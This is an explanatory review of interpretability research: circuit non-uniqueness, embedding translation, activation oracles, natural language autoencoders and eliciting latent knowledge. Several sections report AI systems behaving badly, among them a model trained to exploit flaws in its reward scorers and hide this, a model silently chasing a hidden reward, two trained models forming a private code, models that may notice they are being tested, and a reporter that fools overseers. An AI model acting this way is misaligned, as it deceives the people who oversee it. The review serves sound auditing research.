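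Explanations were generally not unique. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it. Many incompatible circuits remained even when the researchers required a circuit to be accurate and as small as possible. Some random networks also had valid explanations by these standards.

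Toy networks may be unusual, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in small language models from three families. The models answered questions in two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to its villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a question whose answer was Simba. The models then usually preferred "Simba" to "Scar", while overwriting twelve random neurons never had this effect.

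Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed an answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its original answer.

A separate experiment by Yavuz shows how an intervention can mislead. Setting twelve neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so the model seemed to depend on a constant signal that carried no information about any city. The first result alone could have suggested that the neurons stored facts about capitals.

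Circuits that differ in structure may still perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and has to produce D. They searched for circuits with groups of common or rare tokens and found 75, which differed in structure. However, connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The structural differences are therefore weak evidence that the models handle rare tokens with a separate mechanism.

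This suggests that some of the variation comes from the search method and does not affect the explanation. But when *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make, the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether two circuits amount to one explanation.

### Which explanations should count?

The number of explanations also depends on how freely a researcher may translate between the network and an algorithm. Researchers can test a proposed translation with an interchange intervention. If the algorithm has a step that stores the colour, they copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the colour from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

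Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. They also showed this with language models that had random weights. The models could not choose the right name to complete a sentence, but the translations still passed 100 per cent of the tests for that task. A complicated enough translation can contain the whole algorithm, much as a large probe can work out the shape.

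One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this. As of August 2025, no pre-trained language model was known to store a variable non-linearly and use it in that form, though some small networks did. Sutter and colleagues also found that the translation needed for a perfect score became simpler as a model was trained. But linearity is still an assumption about how networks store information, and an interpreter who relies on it will miss anything stored another way.

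Philosophers of science have long had to choose between theories that fit the same data. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they recommend choosing between rival explanations by qualities such as simplicity, fruitfulness and how hard an explanation is to alter without spoiling it. These criteria may rule out some explanations, but in the example with c and s, each algorithm uses two neurons and neither is obviously simpler.

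*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a model that should predict what the network will do, including after an intervention. If several explanations predict equally well, it recommends reporting all of them or asking questions that distinguish them. The two pairs of neurons would be easy to distinguish. Forcing h₁ to zero changes the first pair's result but not the second's, so the two explanations predict different effects inside the network. However, a researcher who found only one pair would have no reason to run that experiment.

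### Can one model be the key to another?

If different models ended up with the same internal language, a dictionary for one would help with all of them. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, which says that models are converging in this way because they all learn from the same world. Barez and colleagues separate a weak version, that models develop similar algorithms, from a strong version, that their internal representations also become alike. They find good support for the weak version in patterns that recur across many models. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from measures of similarity.

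One measure of similarity between models takes a set of texts, finds each text's nearest neighbours in each model, and counts how often those neighbours match. The result can depend on the choice of texts. If only two texts in the set are about cats, they will probably be neighbours in both models, but if thousands are, each one's nearest neighbours may differ between the models. Barez and colleagues report that two studies from 2026, led by Gröger and by Koepke, found results based on similarity measures to be fragile.

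*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) applies this idea to text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages and are common in search engines. Its method, vec2vec, learns to convert one embedding model's vectors into another's through a shared intermediate space. It learns from one collection of vectors from each model, with no passage known to be in both.

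The training combines two techniques from unsupervised translation. A separate network is trained to detect converted vectors, and converting a vector to the second model's format and back should return the original. The training also requires vectors that were close together to stay close after conversion. The converted vectors were very similar to those the second model would have produced for the same passages, even when the two models differed in design and training data.

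This is strong evidence that the embedding models arrange texts in similar ways, but they are a favourable case because developers train them to put passages with similar meanings close together, whereas nothing trains the middle layers of a language model to do that. The method also works only if the arrangement is irregular. If the four coloured shapes sit at the corners of a square in both spaces, eight of the 24 ways of matching them preserve every distance, but only one is correct. The failures that Søgaard and colleagues found with mismatched texts and algorithms are another reason for caution.

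Even a perfect alignment between two models' internal spaces wouldn't tell us what either space means unless we could already read one of them. Suppose the alignment matches direction 12 in one model with direction 40 in another. We then know the two directions play the same role, but not whether that role involves colour, shape or parity. Ventris could borrow the sounds *na* and *ti* from the Cypriot script because scholars already knew how to pronounce it. A match with another undeciphered script would have given him more text to study, but it wouldn't have told him how any of the signs sounded.

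In vec2vec, the second model supplies the missing anchor, because anyone who can run it can turn any passage into a vector and build as many pairs of text and vector as they like. Jha and colleagues used this to recover the subjects of documents from vectors produced by a model they treated as unknown, which is a privacy risk for companies that store such vectors. Knowing the subject of a text would not explain how a network uses the vector to reach its answer.

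Researchers can create paired data for two language models if they can run both themselves. Meng and colleagues fed the same text to two models, paired the activations for each token, and trained a single linear map from one model to the other. They could then describe features of the first model with a system trained on labelled features of the second. The labels came from the passages that activated those features most, and any mistakes in the labels could carry over to the descriptions of the first model's features.

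## Can a model be trained to put its activations into words?

A language model can write about almost anything, so it could in principle describe an activation without choosing from a fixed list of labels. But it is hard to teach a model to do this correctly when nobody knows the right description. Some researchers train a model on activations whose content they already know. Others let it write freely and check whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

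### Activations with known content

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a method that needs no training. A researcher copies an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into another run, in place of one word in a new prompt. If the new prompt is "The name of the city is", the model may continue with the city that the first run's text was about. The logit lens is a special case. But the model isn't trained to process a middle layer's activation in place of a word. Gong and colleagues also cite evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted activation.

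LatentQA trains one language model to answer questions about the activations of another, the target. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target some trait, along with a question about that trait and the correct answer. For example, the prompt might tell the target to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about its tone. Researchers run the target on the prompt and record its activations. The model being trained, usually a copy of the target, then learns to answer the question from those activations.

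Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks, with about a million examples in all. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the model receives activations from a few tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them. Any text can supply examples of the second task, because the text contains the answer.

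All of this training takes its correct answers from the prompt. The researchers know what the prompt contains, and they assume that the activations contain it too. They cannot train the model this way to describe something the target model worked out for itself, because they have no correct answer to give it.

### Do the descriptions add anything to the text?

A model that learns to answer questions about prompts might simply recover the prompt from the activations and answer from that. The answers could be correct and still tell researchers nothing new, since they have the prompt already. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate such methods, for example about a country's currency. They compared both methods with the same language model given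 the original text and no activations:

| Average accuracy, % | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA training | 64 | 61 |
| Patchscopes | 38 | 27 |
| Text only | 64 | 68 |

So a good score on these questions does not show that a method extracts anything from the activations beyond the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most tasks, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the LatentQA model's answers.

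They then made a test with questions that could not be answered from the text alone. They trained target models on biographies of invented people, then gave each model only a person's name. In one version, the facts suited the name, so that a person with a Spanish-sounding name might come from Spain. The LatentQA model named the right country 72 per cent of the time in this version, and 3 per cent of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. When the names and facts were all made up, both methods scored zero on every question.

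The describing model had apparently been guessing from the names, and the reverse experiment supports this. Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the describing model instead of the target, so a faithful description of the target could not have included them. The LatentQA model still gave the made-up answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck may explain some of this.

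Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts and did better. Their oracles for open models answered about 14 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained model. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent correctly, though more varied training made no clear difference there. Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without using it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, while the best earlier method for reading activations did so 4 per cent of the time. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so the oracle can't have found it just by recovering the prompt.

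These results show that activation oracles can extract information that is missing from the text, but an individual answer is still unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles usually answer even without a good basis. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle scored only 0.55 at predicting which of two answers a model was about to give, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The question can also suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian may say yes because the question makes that seem plausible.

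### Rebuilding the activation from the text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two models made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text without a question as a prompt, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

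The process begins with an activation h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target model. The researchers insert it into a fixed prompt in place of a special token, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in total. The reconstructor gets this text but neither h nor the passage that produced it. It contains only the target's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned conversion that gives an estimate of the activation, ĥ. Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

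L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the squared distance between the original and the estimate, averaged over many activations. Ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. This setup is in effect the reconstruction game, with an activation as the target.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

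FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. In the earlier example of four coloured shapes, each activation has two numbers, 0 or 1 for the colour and 0 or 1 for the shape. The average activation is (½, ½), and each object's squared distance from it is ½. If the description of a blue circle says only "blue", the best estimate is (1, ½), with a squared error of ¼. Descriptions like this score 1 − ¼ ÷ ½ = 0.5. Descriptions that give only the parity are true and halve the number of possible objects, but they score 0, just as they were no help in the reconstruction game.

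The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. In their early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text even though the variance explained went up. The two models had developed a private code, much as senders and receivers do.

The researchers prevented this with a warm start. Before the main training, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 many passages, each cut off at a random point, and asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs, kept the verbalizer's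 choice of words close to what it had been after the warm start.

Two things therefore substitute for the missing bilingual text. The first is a large set of activations paired with summaries written by a model that had read the text but had no access to the activations. The second is the command of English that both halves of the NLA inherit from the target. This probably helps the reconstructor most, since it consists of the same layers that produced the activation, and they already respond to "rabbit" in a description much as they do to "rabbit" in a poem.

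Neither substitute guarantees that every word has its usual meaning. Suppose the verbalizer writes "circle" for every square and "square" for every circle, and the reconstructor learns to swap them back. The FVE would be 1, but every statement about shape would be false. The penalty discourages this only if the verbalizer could already distinguish the shapes after the warm start. If it was equally likely to write either word for each shape, the penalty for always swapping the words would be no higher than for always using them correctly.

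### Hidden codes and false details

After the main training, the FVE for three Claude models was between 0.6 and 0.8. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on only the last twelve tokens of the original text, and it reached 0.64. The models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a verbalizer could evidently get a good part of its score by repeating the last few words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some sentences copied from the text, but these did not dominate the descriptions.

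They also looked for private codes by rewriting the descriptions before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. These changes would have destroyed a code that relied on punctuation, word order or odd choices of synonym. But they might not remove the swap of "circle" and "square", because a French translation would use the French word for the wrong shape.

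*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such swaps in small models. The training texts all followed a template, so Dingeto knew what each activation could contain. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor was mostly unaffected by this wording but still used the true statements, so the false wording was a convention between the two models trained together.

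Dingeto also tested a publicly released NLA for the Qwen-2.5-7B model. For each of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, he substituted a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2 per cent of the claims. The test misses a lot, since in a control it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Still, the descriptions as a whole gave good reconstructions, which remained good after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words. The reconstruction score seems to depend on the general subject and very little on the details. One reason may be that many of the details are not in the activation, since a probe recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the overall topic.

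This fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they checked the descriptions against the original text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and even the false ones were usually related to the subject. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. True claims were more likely to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be much help in checking individual claims. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and give little weight to any one detail.

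Dingeto's remedy is to change the target model. During its training, he added simple predictors that had to read chosen facts from its activations. In the small models, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared. In a pretrained model, Pythia-160M, a new verbalizer got the chosen facts right 44 to 46 per cent of the time. The researcher has to choose the facts in advance and supply the right answers, so this method requires known content, which NLAs were meant to do without.

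### Editing a description to change the model

If a description captures something the model uses, it should be possible to change the model's behaviour by changing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times.

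The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 when they applied the NLA to the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

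Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the difference might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

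Descriptions have also led researchers to facts that they could check elsewhere. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and rarely mentioned any other. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts that somebody had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. This is good evidence that the descriptions were about something real, because the training data existed independently of the NLA, as the tripod tablet from Pylos existed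 independently of Ventris's grid.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text picks out the right activation. The text may still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right region. If so, someone could delete the second, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score. If the second claim does bring the reconstruction closer to the original, it raises the score whether or not it is true.

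They interpret the deletion experiment the same way. Removing a false claim related to the text did more harm than removing an unrelated one, as one would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness and truth matters only because true claims tend to be close. All the claims in that experiment were also about the text, and nobody tested claims about what the model was doing.

The steering experiments are the best answer to this objection. If "rewarded" had been an irrelevant addition to the description, changing it would not have affected the model. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice of number, but they point out that the evidence for this came from the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the experiment shows what the state is, since the steering could work whether it is a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions,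 or just a tendency towards certain numbers.

Further experiments could separate some of these readings. If the edit changes which numbers the model treats as rewarded, it should also change the model's answer when asked which numbers earn a reward. A push towards odd numbers would not change that answer. So the objection holds for the reconstruction score, but it doesn't show that the descriptions can't be tested. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest a routine check based on the rabbit experiment, in which an auditor edits one clause of a description and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the clause has no support. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

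The objection is strongest when researchers use NLAs to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if at least one description mentioned a test. In ten of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test in its own words. In a sample of real coding sessions, the figure was 4 per cent. The share flagged in evaluations tended to fall when the researchers rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which responded only to artificial-sounding prompts would produce the same pattern. Nobody can check the descriptions against what the model believed, whereas in the Russian case the researchers could check the training data.

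### An audit with a planted secret

Researchers can get a known answer by planting it in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about a made-up Oxford study. The study listed 52 flaws in the automatic systems that score a model's answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it did. An AI agent then had to investigate the model and find the cause of its strange behaviour.

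Agents that could use an NLA and talk to the model found the cause without access to the training data. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known bias of the scoring system. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The NLA had never trained on the made-up documents, but it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained what that model had learned from them. Li and colleagues' worry that a description may come from the describing model's own knowledge therefore applies here, although an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned may not mind which copy the information comes from. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular quirks but not their cause. When the agents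 could search the documents from the first stage of training, they usually found the made-up study almost at once, and the NLA gave them no further advantage.

### Better reconstructions, worse descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing compared how well Qwen3-8B could answer questions from a text and from an NLA's descriptions of its own activations. They asked for a blogger's age group, the period a piece of prose came from, and the native language of a student writing in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away and phrased each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

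This result is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with their simpler questions, and it suggests that the model's activations contained information the model could not put into words when asked. That information still came from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an NLA may add less for a model that can already put such information into words.

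The researchers then tracked these and other scores through 500 rounds of training, in twelve runs with four versions of the method. Every score improved a great deal in the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at reconstruction and at naming secret words. But they got worse at identifying the historical period, and at naming a plausible method when the model had answered a mathematics problem without writing out any steps.

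Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information improves the reconstruction too little to stay in a short description. The parity example shows how a fact can be true and useful without making the estimate more accurate. An auditor who chose the NLA with the highest FVE might therefore get one that reveals less about how the model reached its answers.

Some scores hardly changed after the early rounds. One was for a task in which the model had answered a question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and the NLA's description had to show whether the hint caused the error. The researchers suspect that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint.

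They had more success in reducing false claims. For the last 50 rounds of training, they also rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, as judged by another model. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm to the other scores. When they had tried this earlier, throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since vague claims are less likely to be false. The judge also ignored any claim it could not check against the text or its likely continuations, including claims about the model's inner state. The method therefore made the descriptions more trustworthy about the text, which people can read anyway, but gave no direct reason to trust their claims about the model's reasoning.

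### Describing what training has changed

An auditor often wants to know how a model has changed since an earlier version, and could use an NLA to describe the difference between the two versions' activations. But NLAs learn from whole activations, so it was unclear whether they could describe a difference between two. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, first tested this with word analogies. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", which should give something close to "queen". Across four models and thousands of such sums, the descriptions contained the expected word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word.

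The NLAs seem to respond to the result of the arithmetic, rather than reaching "queen" by association with the other words. In descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words, the expected word appeared even more often, in 91 to 95 per cent of cases. In sums where the third word's activation, "woman" in this example, had never produced the expected word by itself, the figure was still 77 to 82 per cent. These results are a good sign for reading differences.

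Blasi Núñez and colleagues then used models with secret words, 20 for each of the four original models. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered one's and had the NLA describe the difference. It named the secret word for most of the altered models, usually from positions before the user's message, so the altered model did not have to write anything. The researchers also counted how often the descriptions for one model named another model's secret. This was rare for most words, but "book" and, to a lesser degree, "song" came up for nearly every model, so finding those two proves little.

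*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the altered models' activations without subtracting anything. For twelve models, the descriptions included the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, even though each NLA had been trained only on the original model. But Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on a version of the model that had undergone extensive further training on code.

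They also tested models trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent used each method's output to work out what had changed, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with NLAs, 3.18 with activation oracles and 3.55 with an established method for comparing models. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA descriptions tended to open with a text's genre and format and mention its subject in passing, which misled the agent. This probably comes from the summaries used for the warm start, because the instructions for writing them listed genre among the features to look for.

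Further training on differences helped some NLAs. The researchers trained them on six of the secret-word models and a set of analogies, keeping the reward for reconstruction and adding a bonus for naming the right word. On seven models kept aside for testing, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and mentions of the wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2 per cent. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10 per cent, and almost all of the gain came from words the NLA had sometimes named before the extra training.

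## How can a translation be checked when nobody knows the right one?

Blasi Núñez and colleagues could count how often an NLA named the right secret word because researchers had chosen the words. Most invented signals have no known correct translation, so interpreters have to rely on indirect checks, some of which catch many more mistakes than others.

Take a translator for the parity code that has learned only from red objects, and so reads the second character as the shape. Suppose it also assumes that a 1 in first place means "blue". It then gives these translations:

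| Object | Sender's message | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 00 | red circle |
| red square | 01 | red square |
| blue circle | 11 | blue square |
| blue square | 10 | blue circle |

It is right about every red object and wrong about every blue one.

### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

The weakest check is whether the translation reads well. "Blue square" reads as well as "blue circle", so this check can't reveal that one has been mistaken for the other. Longer texts provide more evidence, and the shuffle test proposed by Paradise and colleagues checks whether a translated conversation makes more sense in its original order than when shuffled. They tried the test on constructed languages and on human languages with little data, where they had correct translations for comparison, and its scores correlated highly with a standard measure of accuracy. But a translator that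 always swaps "circle" and "square" could still pass. If one agent asks for a circle and the other replies that it has found one, the translated agents both talk about a square, and the conversation still makes sense.

A round trip translates a message into English and back. The faulty translator turns 11 into "blue square" and then turns "blue square" back into 11 by using the same dictionary in reverse. All four messages come back unchanged, as they would with any one-to-one dictionary. NLA training has the same weakness, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. In a stricter test, the interpreter shows the sender the object the translation names and checks whether the sender produces the original message. For red objects, the sender always does. For 11, the interpreter would show a blue square and get 10, which reveals the mistake, but an interpreter who had only red objects would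 never find it.

The next check is whether a person and an agent can work together through the translator. If it translates the agent's signal for a blue circle as "blue square", a person asked to fetch the object will bring the wrong one, but the mistake won't matter if the task is only to sort objects by colour. Some tasks, like the driving game, are also easy to complete without understanding anything. After a few failures, a person might also work out that "blue square" means the circle, and the team would then succeed even though the dictionary was still wrong. Andreas and colleagues avoided this problem by using a recording instead of a live person.

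Predicting messages for new combinations is a stronger check because the translator must make each prediction before seeing the sender's message. The faulty translator predicts that the sender will describe a blue square as 11, and the sender's actual message for a blue square refutes this. In a larger code, this check covers only the combinations that the interpreter tries, so if the sender had a different rule for green objects, tests on red and blue ones would not reveal it. Accurate predictions also don't show that any agent uses the messages, as Lowe and colleagues found in their payoff games.

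Intervention directly tests how the receiver uses a message. Suppose the sender describes a blue square as 10 and the interpreter changes the message to 11 before it arrives. The faulty translator predicts that the receiver will now pick the blue square, but the receiver picks the blue circle. The same test on red objects, changing 00 to 01, would not have exposed the mistake, so even a strong check can fail if the interpreter applies it to too few cases.

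An intervention can also miss whatever lies outside the parts that the researcher changes. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that computes 3x + 2 with three internal parts, only one of which belongs to the proposed explanation. That part responds to interventions just as the explanation predicts, yet the other two still affect the answer. A translation that is too flexible causes a different problem, because it can match almost any network to any algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues proved. They repeated an earlier experiment in which the first layer of a network had seemed easier than later layers to match to certain algorithms. The difference disappeared when they allowed more complicated translations.

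The strongest check is to plant a known meaning in the signals and see whether the translation method recovers it. A researcher could train a sender to use the parity code, apply the method to some of its messages, and compare the result with that code. This shows definitively whether the method recovered the planted code, but it is only indirect evidence about a code that nobody planted, because the method may not work equally well on both.

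### What if nobody can check the blue objects?

An interpreter of the parity code can always find a blue object and look at it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the AI safety research organisation Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes a situation where this is impossible.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted footage, and the system learns to choose plans whose footage looks good to them. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake in its place, or tamper with the camera so that the vault still looks normal. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor would have to represent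 the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

Engineers could add a second output, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be certain of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks for the point where the diamond is and reports the place.
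- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

In training, people can see what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is safe. The training situations correspond to the red objects, and the undetectable thefts to the blue ones. Adding the thefts to the training data would not help, because people would label them wrongly. If people also make mistakes on the training examples, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it copies those mistakes.

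Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. They describe how training could produce a human simulator, but don't show that it would. They also find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, but they have no argument that it must.

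One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the footage and the plan. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn that reward without revealing what the state means. It could use the state as a source of randomness to choose among the explanations that a person would consider possible.

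### Looking for a model's beliefs through logic

People who don't know the right answers may still know a rule that the answers must follow. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses this rule to look for a model's beliefs in its activations.

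The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". It gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records an activation each time. It then subtracts the average activation for all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the last word itself makes less difference. Finally, it trains a probe to turn each activation into a probability that the answer is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", the training makes this loss as small as possible:

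loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalizes it when neither probability is low, which discourages it from always answering ½. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS answered 71.2 per cent correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's rose from 82.1 to 83.8. This result is consistent with CCS recovering something closer to what the model computed than to what it wrote. However, these prompts did not mislead most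 of the other models.

The loss also doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, which required some correct labels. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could help identify the right reading without labels.

### Everything else that passes the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can pass the logical test by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If h is 1 when the question mentions an animal and 0 when it doesn't, a probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of exactly zero, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

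The proof doesn't show that a simple probe can compute every such property, or that training will find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they asked a language model, Chinchilla, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance, and in many runs the probe perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Two standard methods for finding patterns in data, which don't use the logic of negation, also picked out the added words.

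The researchers also tried a distraction more likely to appear in real questions than "Banana". They told the model that Alice was an expert on film reviews and added her opinion of each one, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

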